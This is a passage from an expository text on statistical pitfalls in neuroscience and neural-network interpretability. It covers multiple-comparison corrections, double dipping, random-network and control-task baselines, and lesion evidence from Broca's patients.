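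In the fuller journal version, Bennett and colleagues checked how often researchers corrected for multiple comparisons. About 71% of 490 fMRI studies published in five journals in 2008 had done so, but only 9 of 42 at one conference poster session had. Many researchers instead used a somewhat stricter threshold and ignored small clusters. Bennett and colleagues cite a simulation in which a threshold of 0.005 with a minimum cluster of ten voxels almost always produced a false positive in pure noise.

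The salmon works as a control because everyone knows the right answer in advance. It doesn't show that any particular study was wrong. Méloux and colleagues borrowed it for the title of their paper, which argues that AI interpretability has similar failures.

### Double dipping

Correcting for multiple comparisons limits the number of false findings, but researchers can still overestimate the size of an effect if they measure it in the same data they used to select it.

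*Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies of Emotion, Personality, and Social Cognition* (Vul, Harris and colleagues, 2009) investigated published correlations that seemed too high to be possible. One study of 13 people reported a correlation of 0.88 between distress at being rejected and activity in one brain region. Random error in either measure lowers the expected correlation, which equals the true correlation multiplied by the square root of the product of the two measures' reliabilities (how closely repeated measurements agree). Vul's team put reliability at about 0.8 for personality tests and 0.7 for fMRI, so even a true correlation of 1 should give a measured correlation of just under 0.75.

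"Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies of Emotion, Personality, and Social Cognition" examined 55 articles that reported correlations between brain activity and personality measures. The researchers behind 53 of them answered questions about how they had calculated the correlations. For 28 articles, they had correlated activity in every voxel with the personality measure, kept the voxels with the strongest correlations, and reported the correlation in those voxels using the same data. Most of the highest correlations came from these articles.

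To show the effect, Vul's team simulated experiments with ten people, 10,000 voxels and no real correlations. They kept the voxels that correlated positively with personality at *p* < 0.01. With only ten people, a correlation has to be above about 0.7 to pass that threshold, so every selected voxel seemed strongly linked to personality, and the scatter plots looked convincing.

The temperature at a weather station on Adak Island, Alaska, had a correlation of −0.87 with a set of share prices. This correlation came from comparing ten days of temperatures with 3,315 shares and averaging the best matches, so it is no reason to expect those shares to track the temperature on later days.

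Double dipping can also create a false difference between groups. One of the surveyed studies reported that activity in a voxel of the insula, a brain region, correlated with jealousy at 0.88 in men and −0.03 in women. But the researchers had picked that voxel because of its correlation in men, so only the men's figure was inflated. Another region, picked using the women's data, showed the opposite pattern.

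The practice extended beyond personality research. *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience* (Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues, 2009) checked all 134 fMRI papers published in five leading journals in 2008 and found at least one analysis of this kind in 57 of them (42%). The mistake can be subtle. A simulation described by MRC CBU, a brain research unit in Cambridge, has four conditions, A to D, with no real difference between A and B. Selecting a region because it responds more to A than to D favours voxels where random noise happened to raise the response to A. The region therefore also appears to respond more to A than to B, at *p* < 0.01. Selecting the region using separate data removes this false difference.

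Yarkoni (2009) agreed that many of the correlations were far too high, but mainly blamed the combination of small samples and strict thresholds. This combination inflates correlations whether or not anyone analyses the selected voxels again, an effect that Marek and colleagues later measured.

Vul's team recommends using half the data to choose the voxels and the other half to measure the correlation. The drawback for brain studies is that each half has fewer scans. Splitting the data should be routine for neural networks, because researchers can usually write or collect more prompts.

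Choosing an exceptional case carries the same risk. Suppose twenty models each have a true accuracy of 50%, and a team gives each one ten questions. The best of the twenty will get about eight right on average. If the team picks that model for study and reports its accuracy as 80%, it has used the same ten questions to select the model and to measure its ability. On new questions, the model would probably get about half right.

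*Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* gives a similar example in which researchers sort neurons by their activity before a treatment. Neurons that started low tend to rise and those that started high tend to fall, even if the treatment does nothing, because each starting value was partly due to chance.

### Searching 16,000 features

Suppose a team has 100 film reviews, half positive, and a sparse autoencoder with 16,000 features. They want to find the features that track whether a review is positive. If none do, testing each one at 0.05 will still give about 800 false positives, and testing at 0.001 will give about 16. The strongest correlation will typically be about 0.39 by chance.

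Rarely active features are especially misleading. If each of the 16,000 features were active on three randomly chosen reviews, about 1,900 of them would be active only on positive ones. Each would look like a perfect detector of praise to anyone who read its top examples.

A Bonferroni correction for 16,000 tests lowers the threshold to about 0.000003. To pass, a correlation would need to reach about 0.44 with 100 reviews, but only about 0.05 with 10,000, so the correction is much less of an obstacle when more data is easy to collect. But the team has to count every test they ran. If they tried five layers and four ways of scoring, they ran 320,000 tests.

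The Bonferroni correction limits the chance of even one false positive, which is often stricter than necessary. A team that wants a list of features for further study may accept a few false ones, so it can instead limit the false discovery rate, the expected proportion of selected features that are false. The usual method is the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure. The researchers sort the *m* *p* values from smallest to largest and compare the *k*th with (*k*/*m*) × *q*, where *q* is the false discovery rate they will accept. They find the largest *k* whose *p* value is no greater than this threshold, then select that result and every result before it in the list. Here are eight *p* values with *q* = 0.05.

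| Rank | *p* value | Threshold | Below threshold? | Selected? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.00625 | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | 0.008 | 0.0125 | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | 0.020 | 0.01875 | No | Yes |
| 4 | 0.023 | 0.025 | Yes | Yes |
| 5 | 0.041 | 0.03125 | No | No |
| 6 | 0.090 | 0.0375 | No | No |
| 7 | 0.340 | 0.04375 | No | No |
| 8 | 0.700 | 0.05 | No | No |

The procedure selects four results, including the third, which misses its own threshold. Bonferroni would select only the first, and using no correction would select five. The reasoning is that if all eight were false, we would expect about 8 × 0.025 = 0.2 of them to have *p* values below 0.025. Four do, so roughly 0.2 of those 4, or 5%, are probably false.

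Burns, Thomason and Tansey (2020), in *Interpreting Black Box Models via Hypothesis Testing*, use this procedure to find the parts of an input that affect a model's answer. They note that the guarantee holds if the tests are independent or positively related in certain ways. The Benjamini-Yekutieli version keeps the guarantee under any dependence, but with 16,000 tests its thresholds are about ten times stricter.

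The guarantee on the false discovery rate applies to the whole list of selected features, on average over many studies. If a team selects 200 features at a false discovery rate of 5% and then writes about the three that make the best story, the proportion of false discoveries among those three could be much higher.

### Fake features as controls

Features in a sparse autoencoder are often correlated, so one unrelated to sentiment may seem relevant because it tends to be active alongside one that is related. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) deals with this by generating a fake copy of each feature, called a knockoff, without using the sentiment labels. The knockoffs have the same pattern of correlations as the real features.

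A classifier then learns to predict sentiment from the real features and the knockoffs together. Each feature's score, *W*, is the size of the weight the classifier gives it minus the size of the weight it gives the knockoff. If a feature adds nothing to the prediction, it is as likely to lose to its knockoff as to beat it. The number of features with large negative scores is therefore an estimate of how many large positive scores are due to chance. The method picks the lowest threshold τ for which

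(1 + number with *W* ≤ −τ) / (number with *W* ≥ τ) ≤ *q*

Enkhbayar applied this to Pythia-70M, a small language model, using 4,096 sentences from film reviews and *q* = 0.1. Of 512 features, 129 passed. The formula implies that at most 11 others had equally large negative scores.

This is much better than choosing features by eye, but the paper goes too far when it concludes that about a quarter of the features carry real information about sentiment and the rest are noise or spurious. The method can't show that the features it rejects are uninformative, since it may have missed some that matter. Enkhbayar also tested only the 512 features with the highest average activation, out of the autoencoder's 32,768. The other 98% probably include many that are rarely active but informative.

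The guarantee also depends on how well the knockoffs imitate the real features. Enkhbayar generated them from a bell-curve model, but a sparse feature is exactly zero most of the time. The program also draws knockoffs at random, so a second run could select a somewhat different set of features.

Some of the supporting evidence is double dipping, meaning that it uses the same data for selection or training and then for testing. The paper reports that the selected features' average score was 5.4 times the average size of the rejected features' scores, but those features were selected for their high scores. Taking the top quarter of bell-curve noise would give a ratio of about 2. The classifier's accuracy of 77.4% was also measured on the sentences it was trained on. Enkhbayar also describes the features with the most negative scores as actively misleading. This explanation is post hoc, because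 the method uses negative scores to estimate what chance alone produces.

Even a perfect correction for multiple testing would not show whether a feature affects what the model does. In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) selected features with tests of association, corrected by the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, and then removed them one at a time. In one example, Gemma-2-9B gave "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 as the language people speak in Turkey. Removing the top-ranked feature barely changed this, while removing the 23rd raised it to 0.403. They chose this example afterwards for its contrast, but their wider results agree with it. In every combination of model and task, sets of features chosen by estimated effect changed answers more than sets chosen by correlation. The top-ranked feature may have been associated with the answer,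 as the corrected tests indicated, but a stronger association didn't mean a larger effect.

### Tests that allow for peeking

Researchers who test a circuit often check the results as they come in and stop when they look good, which makes false positives more likely. If there is no effect, and a researcher checks ten times at equal intervals and stops as soon as *p* is below 0.05, the chance of a false positive is about 19%.

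*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) describes a way to check the results repeatedly without this penalty. It replaces the usual confidence interval with a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that have at least a 95% chance of all containing the true value, however long the experiment runs. A researcher can therefore stop at any point, for any reason.

A simple way to build a confidence sequence is to divide the 5% risk of error among all the possible stopping points, giving less to each later one. This makes the intervals wide. After 2,000 tests, each scored between 0 and 1, the margin of error is about 0.070, compared with 0.030 for the same kind of interval with a sample size fixed in advance.

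Asiaee's preferred method is based on betting. A hypothetical gambler starts with £1 and bets against the claim that a circuit's average score is 0.90. If the claim is true, the bets are fair, and the chance that the gambler's money ever reaches £20 is at most one in 20. So if it reaches £20, the researcher can reject 0.90 at the 5% level. The researcher repeats this for every possible average, and the values that aren't rejected form an interval. When the scores vary little, the interval narrows quickly.

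Asiaee tested this on circuits in GPT-2 small for choosing the right name, the task that Wang's team had studied. Each test ran the model on a corrupted prompt, restored the circuit's activations from a clean prompt, and measured how much of the correct behaviour returned. For a circuit of 13 attention heads, the average recovery was 0.972. The betting method needed 102 tests to establish that the true average was at least 0.90, and 357 for 0.95. The simpler method needed 1,875 for 0.90 and had not established 0.95 after 2,000 tests.

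Researchers can also search for failures during the test without biasing the average. Suppose a difficult kind of intervention makes up 10% of the cases the claim covers. A researcher draws 70% of the tests from the normal mix and devotes the other 30% to the difficult kind, which then makes up 37% of all tests. Each difficult test gets a weight of 10/37, or 0.27, and every other test gets 90/63, or 1.43, so the weighted average still describes the original mix. In Asiaee's experiments, this scheme was better for finding failures than for confirming that a circuit was good. One network that needed 64 tests under normal sampling needed 131 under this scheme.

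A confidence sequence allows for repeated looks at one component, but not for choosing the best of many. Asiaee suggests a Bonferroni correction as one remedy. For a scan of all 144 heads in GPT-2 small, the gambler would have to turn £1 into £2,880 instead of £20.

Khera, in *Anytime-Valid Hypothesis Testing for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Validation*, combines the betting approach with a version of the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure. Each feature has its own gambler, who bets on whether removing it harms the model's performance. On the same name-choosing task, this method found 6 of 89 candidate features at a false discovery rate of 5%, while knockoffs found none. The comparison isn't quite fair to knockoffs, which test for association rather than the effect of removal. If Khera used the same formula as Enkhbayar, knockoffs also couldn't have found just six features, because with *q* = 0.05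 the 1 in the numerator requires selecting at least 20 or none.

These methods make an estimate reliable, but researchers still have to decide what to estimate. Asiaee compared a network for recognising handwritten digits with a version that kept half of the units in one layer, swapping values between images in both networks. The two gave the same answer 99% of the time when each unit had a 10% chance of being swapped, but only 69% of the time when the chance was 50%. Both figures are correct, but researchers can't tell from either one whether the smaller network works in the same way as the original. The choice of score matters too. In Asiaee's GPT-2 experiment, a circuit of just three heads had a recovery of 0.964, so a high recovery score is weak evidence that a circuit is complete.

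### When one case is enough

A single case can refute a universal claim. Many researchers had assumed that a threshold of 0.001 was strict enough for a search of thousands of voxels. A scan of one dead salmon showed that it wasn't, and scanning another hundred would have added little.

One case can also prove that something exists, if the evidence for that case is strong. Researchers can search for the case as long as they like, provided they then confirm it with new data. Suppose a team searches 16,000 features for one that makes a model's reviews more positive, then tests only the best candidate on thousands of new prompts. If it works, the 15,999 failures don't weaken the claim that such a feature exists. They would matter if the team had reported only the search result.

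A single prediction fixed in advance needs no correction for multiple comparisons, because there is only one test. If Diamond's team had written down before counting that Einstein would have fewer neurons per glial cell in left area 39, their *p* value of 0.028 would have been significant without correction. It would have been reasonable evidence that this piece of tissue was unusual, but not that the difference had anything to do with his ability in physics.

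A successful prediction supports a theory more strongly when the result would have been unlikely if the theory were false. If a result has a 90% chance under the theory and a 5% chance otherwise, observing it multiplies the odds in favour of the theory by 18. If the prediction is so vague that it would come true 75% of the time anyway, success multiplies the odds by at most about 1.3. The prediction Witelson's team made about Einstein's parietal lobes was closer to the vague kind.

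Researchers can learn very little from a single case about how common a mechanism is. If they pick one model at random and find a certain mechanism in it, they can conclude with 95% confidence only that at least 5% of such models have it. This lower bound doesn't hold if they picked the model because it was exceptional.

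## Control tests on random networks and meaningless labels

Correcting for multiple comparisons removes patterns that come from noise, but a real, repeatable pattern can still have nothing to do with what a network learned. To check for this, researchers can run the same analysis after scrambling the network's weights or replacing the labels with meaningless ones, so that there is no learned mechanism to find.

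If the method finds an equally convincing mechanism in a control test, its finding in the trained network is weak evidence. Suppose a method gives a convincing explanation for 90% of networks that have learned a mechanism and 85% of networks that haven't. Getting an explanation then multiplies the odds that there is a mechanism by only 0.90/0.85, or about 1.06.

### Saliency maps

A saliency map highlights the parts of an image that seem to matter most to a network's answer. The simplest kind shows the gradient, which is how much a slight change in each pixel would change the score for a label such as "bird". Guided backpropagation is a variant that discards negative values while working back through the network.

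In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether these maps depend on what a network has learned. They took Inception v3, which recognises objects in photographs, and replaced its weights with random numbers one block at a time, starting nearest the output. After each step they redrew the maps and compared them with the originals.

The gradient maps changed, but the guided backpropagation maps stayed the same even when the whole network was random, so they can't show what the network had learned about birds.

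For two other methods, integrated gradients and gradient-times-input, the result depended on how the team compared the maps. The outline of the bird was still visible after several blocks of scrambling. But when the team considered whether each pixel counted for or against the answer, the correlation with the original map fell to zero almost immediately. Both methods in effect multiply the gradient by the image itself, so the image remains visible in the map even when the gradient is meaningless.

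The team also shuffled the labels on training images, such as handwritten digits, and trained networks until they had memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels. These networks could only guess on new images, yet guided backpropagation still highlighted most of the digit. An edge detector, which uses no neural network, produced strikingly similar pictures. A viewer can easily mistake the outline of a bird for the reason the network answered "bird".

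*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) objects that the test's outcome depends on the images. If a picture contains a single object, a good explanation and an edge detector will both outline it, so scrambling the network may barely change the map. The paper therefore uses pictures with two objects, such as a shape and a digit, and trains one network to name the shape and another to name the digit. The maps highlighted whichever object determined the answer and looked different from a random network's maps. Guided backpropagation passed this version of the test.

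So a method can fail because the test images were too easy. But that doesn't explain the guided backpropagation maps of ordinary photographs, which stayed the same however the network was changed.

### Probes with arbitrary labels

When a probe predicts a property accurately, the network may represent that property, or the probe may have learned it from its own training examples. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to distinguish these cases. They trained probes on ELMo, a 2018 language model, to label each word in a sentence with one of 45 parts of speech. For the control task, they randomly assigned one of the 45 labels to each word in the vocabulary and kept it the same in every sentence, so "dog" might always be labeled an adverb.

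ELMo can't have learned these labels, so the probe has to memorise them word by word. Hewitt and Liang call the gap between the two accuracies the probe's selectivity. The table gives percentages for ELMo's first layer.

| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One much smaller hidden layer | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

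All three probes did equally well on the real grammar labels. But the probe with 1,000 hidden units learned the meaningless labels almost as well, so its 97.3% accuracy on the real ones is weak evidence about ELMo.

Hewitt and Liang also used the linear probe to compare ELMo with untrained layers placed on top of its word representations. The figures for random labels can be calculated from the other two columns.

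| Source of the activations | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Untrained layers | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |
| ELMo, first layer | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| ELMo, second layer | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |

The untrained network and the random labels lead to different conclusions about ELMo's second layer. The probe's part-of-speech accuracy is barely higher on that layer than on untrained layers, which might suggest that training added nothing about parts of speech. But the probe was much worse at memorising random labels from the second layer, which suggests that individual words are harder to identify there. To reach 96.6% on parts of speech anyway, it must have relied more on something other than word identity, which Hewitt and Liang think came from training.

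Low selectivity can mean that the probe is good at memorising, or that the network makes words easy to tell apart. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) introduces a probe that scored 74.48% on random labels, only 19.80 points below its score on the real ones. By selectivity it was the worst probe in the comparison, although the paper's other tests pointed the opposite way. The paper questions whether success on random labels is due to the probe alone. Hewitt and Liang's figures support this doubt, because a single kind of probe scored 75.7% on random labels with untrained layers and 65.2% with ELMo's second layer.

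The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still takes high selectivity as a sign that a representation "genuinely encodes" the property. That is reasonable if "genuinely encodes" means only that the representation contains the information, not that the network uses it.

### Sparse autoencoders on random networks

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They also used several randomised versions of each model, including the model before any training and versions with new random weights of about the same size as the trained ones, with or without the original word embeddings (the list of numbers each token starts with). As a stricter control, they fed the trained model fresh noise in place of every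 token, even when a word was repeated.

They then had a language model describe 100 features from each autoencoder. To score a description, they gave the same model texts with certain tokens marked and had it judge from the description whether the marks were in the right places. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the noise control scored close to chance. The trained and randomised versions differed more clearly in the smallest models.

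For example, one feature from layer 20 of a fully randomised network responded to the token "Stark" in Starkville, Tony Stark and the name of a lighting company, Stark Raving Solutions. The feature detects only this token, but the language model explained it post hoc as responding to nouns for people or entities with authority over something.

A random network can produce such features because it keeps much of the structure of its input. Suppose a word's embedding is a combination of a few feature directions, *s*₁*d*₁ + *s*₂*d*₂. Multiplying it by a random matrix *W* gives

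*W*(*s*₁*d*₁ + *s*₂*d*₂) = *s*₁(*Wd*₁) + *s*₂(*Wd*₂)

The directions have changed, but the same few features are active with the same strengths, so an autoencoder can still find them. Real layers are more complicated than a matrix, but in Heap's toy experiments random layers also seemed to preserve this structure or add to it. The team did not determine which of these effects explains their main result.

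Heap and colleagues did find a difference that the scores didn't reflect. In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, while features of the randomised models still responded to only one or a few. Some features of the trained models responded to many different tokens and still fitted their descriptions, as one would hope of a feature that represents a concept. They also cite earlier work on chess, in which autoencoders extracted far more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones. A chess idea such as a fork (one piece attacking two at once) doesn't correspond to any single token, so a random network can't easily pass it along.

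Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised the autoencoder instead and kept the language model, Gemma-2-2B, fully trained. In one version they fixed the feature directions at random, and in another they fixed at random which inputs activated each feature. In a third, the directions could move during training but had to stay close to their random starting points.

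| Measure | Fully trained autoencoder | Partly random versions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of variation in the activations reproduced | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| How well descriptions fit the features | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Predicting concepts from a few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Making targeted edits to the model | 0.72 | 0.73 |

These results are worrying for anyone who uses such scores to show that an autoencoder has found the right features. But the partly random versions could still learn a lot. In the third version, each direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated, so it could still reach a similarity of 0.6 with a direction unrelated to that starting point. In all three versions, the rest of the autoencoder could also adapt to a trained network. The scores may therefore be high partly because these versions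 did learn something.

Korznikov and colleagues have stronger evidence from artificial data, where they knew the true features. They generated activations from 3,200 features, with about 20 active at a time and some much more common than others. Three of four autoencoder designs reproduced 71% of the variation but recovered only 7–9% of the features, nearly all of them common ones. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%, and 99.9% when all the features were equally common. Heap's team mainly used TopK, so their autoencoders may have recovered more of the real features than most designs would.

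Testing on data with a known answer also catches methods that never find anything, which would pass every test on a random network.

### Matching a network to an algorithm

Causal abstraction is a stricter way to support a claim about mechanism. Suppose a team thinks that Model 7, the date-adding model from the first section, adds the number of days to the starting date and then subtracts the length of the month. They have to say which part of the activations holds the total, then use activation patching on that part to check whether the answer changes as it would under that algorithm. The rule linking the algorithm's variables to the activations is called an alignment map.

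Most researchers use linear maps, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require them. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under reasonable assumptions, any network can be matched to any algorithm if the map can be arbitrarily complicated. Méloux and colleagues cite this work as evidence that causal abstraction can produce explanations even for random networks.

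As with large probes, a flexible enough map can perform the computation that the team credits to the network. Restricting the map to linear rules avoids this, but it would hide any variables that the network stores non-linearly. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to choose how much complexity to allow. A successful match therefore depends on an assumption about how the network stores information, and the interventions alone can't justify that assumption.

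### A random BERT that seemed to recognise praise

Méloux and colleagues, who presented their paper at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, ran a neural-network version of the dead salmon study. They gave 300 sentences from IMDb film reviews to a copy of BERT with random weights and averaged its activations over each sentence. For every layer, they found the main directions in which the sentences' averaged activations differed and tested whether position along each direction correlated with the review being positive. Some of the correlations were significant at *p* < 0.05. The team deliberately did not correct for multiple comparisons, and they don't expect the correlations to remain significant after such a correction.

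They also trained a probe on the random network's activations, and it predicted the sentiment of sentences it had not seen better than chance. This is possible because "awful" and "wonderful" produce different activations even in a random network, and a probe can learn which activations go with which sentiment.

Their remedy is to compare the trained network with random networks rather than with guessing. For a probe, the test works like this:

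1. Train the probe on the trained network and record its accuracy.
2. Make *B* copies of the network with the same architecture and new random weights.
3. Train a new probe on each copy, in exactly the same way, and record its accuracy.
4. Count how many of the copies did at least as well as the trained network, and calculate

*p* = (1 + number of copies that did at least as well) / (*B* + 1)

If none of 20 copies matches the trained network, *p* is 1/21, or 0.048. If one does, *p* is 2/21, or 0.095, which is above the usual 0.05 threshold for significance. The same procedure works for other methods if researchers replace accuracy with a suitable score, such as a circuit's faithfulness.

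A random network still has up to a 5% chance of passing this test at the usual threshold, so Méloux and colleagues' claim that no dead salmon artefacts can remain after it is a little too strong. Testing every layer raises the risk that at least one will pass by chance. BERT has 12 layers, so a Bonferroni correction would require at least 239 random copies before any layer could pass.

They applied the test to three tasks. On sentiment, with 1,000 sentences, every layer of the trained BERT did far better than guessing, but no layer did significantly better than 20 random copies. If they used the 0.05 threshold, at least one copy must have matched each layer. The trained network's advantage grew in the later layers, and the test could easily have missed a real difference, since one lucky copy out of 20 is enough to make a result non-significant.

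In the part-of-speech task with 500 sentences, only the middle layers remained significantly better than the random copies, and the effects were much smaller than they had seemed against a simple baseline. The remaining finding was also the one with the most support, since earlier research had found that the middle layers were best at this task.

The third task was to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names, using Pythia-160M. The team made 100 copies of the model, keeping the trained embeddings and randomising only the layers after them. A probe on the embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation in location, and this fell to about 38% after the random layers. The trained layers did slightly better than the random ones, and by the end of the network the difference was about 25 times the standard deviation among the random copies.

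The copies probably all scored nearly the same, so even a modest improvement would be many standard deviations. Most of the geographical information the probe could read was already in the embeddings, but a researcher who compared the final layer only with guessing would have credited that information to the whole network.

### A random network is not a dead fish

Any brain activity the scanner seemed to find in the salmon was false, because the salmon was dead. A random network, however, does process its input, so what researchers find in one can be true. The random BERT's activations do contain information about sentiment, but it would be a mistake to say that BERT learned to put it there. Heap and colleagues similarly note that an autoencoder may be accurately describing the simple computation a random network performs. The useful measure is therefore how much more researchers find in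 the trained network than in a random one.

A high score on a random network may also reflect a flaw in the score rather than in the features, because the score can miss real differences between trained and random networks. Heap and colleagues say they are not claiming that autoencoders learn nothing extra from trained networks, and their count of how many tokens a feature responds to did differ between the two kinds of network. So when a method scores as well on a random network as on a trained one, researchers still have to find out whether a better measure would tell them apart.

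Passing, however, proves little, and Méloux and colleagues themselves call it a low bar. An untrained network can't do anything, so almost anything learned in training will pass. If Model 7 has a feature for the month of March, it will probably be much clearer than anything in a scrambled copy. But the nineteen models that can't add dates have also learned what March is, and they may have the same feature.

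### Choosing the control

A control should lack the feature being tested but otherwise be as similar as possible, so the right control depends on the claim.

| Claim about a finding | Suitable control |
| --- | --- |
| It is not just an artefact of the method | Fresh noise in place of the input |
| The network learned it in training | A network with untrained or scrambled weights |
| The later layers add it | Trained embeddings with scrambled layers after them |
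| The network represents it, and the probe did not simply memorise it | Arbitrary labels that the probe could memorise |
| It is related to a particular ability | A similar model without the ability |
| It developed along with the ability | Earlier checkpoints of the same model |
| This part matters more than others | Random parts of the same size |

Heap's team found that networks with scrambled weights resembled the trained model more closely than the model did before training, perhaps because training changes the overall size of the weights and scrambling preserves it. Someone who used only the untrained model as a control might have mistaken this difference in size for a sign of learning.

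Models without the ability are the most relevant control for a rare ability, as ordinary brains are for Einstein's. The team studying Model 7 should repeat their whole search on each of the nineteen failed models, not just check unit 212, because another model's rollover unit could be anywhere in the network. The failed models may differ from Model 7 in other ways, such as being worse at arithmetic in general.

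Earlier checkpoints (copies saved during training) avoid some of these problems. Unit 212 is the same unit from one checkpoint to the next, so researchers can follow it, much as Woollett and Maguire scanned the same men before and after they learned London's streets. But a model gets better at many things at once, so if the rollover unit and date addition both appear between the first checkpoint and the last, thousands of other changes do too. The evidence is much better if researchers save many checkpoints and the unit and the ability appear within the same short stretch of training.

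Standard controls sometimes fail to test the most likely alternative explanation, so researchers have to design a control that does. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether a state copied from a model's step-by-step reasoning will help the model recover the right answer. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting how early a state comes. Completely random labels would not rule this out, so the paper shuffles the success labels only among states from the same position. A control probe trained on these labels can still learn that early states do better, but nothing else. All 50 real probes beat the control, by an average of 0.28 for one model and 0.26 for the other, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

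A control can also be irrelevant to the claim. Méloux and colleagues list random rotations of a layer's activations among the controls that take little compute, since they need no retraining. Rotation mixes all the neurons together, so it is a good control for the claim that a single neuron stands for a concept, much like the random directions that Bolukbasi's team used on BERT. But a linear probe can read exactly the same information before and after the rotation, so its accuracy would barely change whether or not the network had learned anything.

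To test whether a group of neurons causes a behavior, researchers can compare the effect of ablating it with that of ablating random groups of the same size. The random groups should also be about as active as the group being tested. Many neurons are silent on any given prompt, and removing them does nothing, so without this match almost any active group will look important.

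## Lesions, ablations and other interventions

If an ability disappears when part of a brain or neural network is removed, the ability probably depended on that part somehow. Comparing the sizes or activity of parts can't show this. Researchers can run this test precisely in a neural network. They couldn't remove part of Einstein's brain while he was alive to see whether he could still do physics, but illness and injury sometimes provide a rough version of the test in other people.

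### Broca's two patients

Louis Victor Leborgne suddenly lost his speech at 30 and spent the next 21 years in Bicêtre Hospital in Paris. Whatever anyone asked him, he answered "tan". *From Phineas Gage and Monsieur Leborgne to H.M* describes how he came to the surgeon Paul Broca in 1861 with gangrene in his leg. Broca had just attended a meeting about a patient whose doctor had tested the idea that speech depends on the frontal lobes. Leborgne died a few days later, and Broca found damage on the surface of his left frontal lobe.

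Broca had a hypothesis before he saw the brain, and damage that spared the frontal lobes would have counted against it. But the frontal lobes make up about a third of the cortex, so a large lesion had a fair chance of reaching them.

A few months later Broca examined Lelong, an 84-year-old who could say only five words after a stroke. His brain damage was in roughly the same place as the first patient's. Broca concluded that speech needs the third frontal convolution, a ridge low on the side of the frontal lobe. Lelong's case was a test of this narrower claim, which the first case had suggested.

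Broca preserved both brains in alcohol without dissecting them, so he couldn't tell how deep the damage went. Dronkers, Plaisant and colleagues (2007) scanned them with MRI in *Paul Broca's historic cases*. Leborgne's left hemisphere was up to 50% narrower than his right. The insula, a region hidden beneath the Sylvian fissure, was gone, and so was the whole length of the superior longitudinal fasciculus, a bundle of fibres that connects the front and back of the brain. The worst frontal damage was in front of the region that neuroscientists now call Broca's area. Lelong's stroke had damaged only the rear part of that region, but he also had lesions in the fibre bundle.

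Both men therefore had damage in at least two places that might matter for speech, and comparing the men can't separate the effects of each. People with new damage confined to Broca's area are often mute or have distorted speech for a few weeks, then largely recover. Dronkers and colleagues conclude that damage to this area alone would probably not have silenced Leborgne and Lelong permanently, and that the lesions around the fibre bundle may have contributed.

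Broca had reasoned that Leborgne's disease spread over many years, that speech went first, and that the most obvious damage must be the oldest. This was sensible, but he was guessing at the order of the damage, because he saw the brain only after Leborgne died. *Broca's aphasiacs* (2009), by contrast, says that imaging of the two brains has partly vindicated him. The two views are compatible if Broca's area contributes to speech but a lasting loss of speech also depends on damage elsewhere.

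### Two patients with opposite losses

*The Long View of Language Localization* observes that models of how the brain supports the mind have been based on single patients. Researchers value these patients because their symptoms are unusually pure or severe, their condition is stable and they are willing to take part in years of tests. These are good reasons to study someone, but selecting patients this way also favours people whose brains seem to divide neatly into parts.

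Suppose that patient A, after damage to one brain region, scores 90% on a grammar test and 40% on an arithmetic test. Neuropsychologists call this a dissociation. The arithmetic test may be harder, in which case damage almost anywhere would lower that score first. The dissociation alone therefore does not show that the region is specialized for arithmetic.

A double dissociation rules this out. Suppose patient B, with damage to a different region, scores 50% on grammar and 85% on arithmetic. If both tests drew on a single general resource, the patient with more of it left would do at least as well on both. Write *r* for the amount each patient has left:

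- A beats B on grammar, so *r*(A) > *r*(B).
- B beats A on arithmetic, so *r*(B) > *r*(A).

Sometimes one patient fails a first test but passes a second, while another patient does the reverse. If difficulty alone explained both results, each test would have to be harder than the other, which is impossible. The two tests must therefore depend on at least two things that damage can affect separately. This is the strongest argument researchers can build from single patients, because each patient serves as a control for the other.

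Suppose one patient loses grammar but keeps arithmetic, and another, with damage to a different brain region, loses arithmetic but keeps grammar. This double dissociation doesn't show that either region is dedicated to one ability. Grammar and arithmetic could share nearly all their machinery and differ in one small component each. The two patients may also have differed before they fell ill.

Searching through many patients can also produce false double dissociations. If a clinic tests 200 patients who have no real dissociation, and 5% show a significant difference between two scores by chance, about five will do better on grammar and five on arithmetic. Pairing one patient from each group gives about 25 apparent double dissociations. Retesting the chosen patients with new questions would show that most of these are due to chance.

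### Breaking a games processor

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied the methods of neuroscience to a system that engineers already understand completely. They used a detailed simulation of the 3,510 transistors (tiny electrical switches) in the processor of an early Atari games console. They removed the transistors one at a time and checked whether the processor could still start each of three games: *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*.

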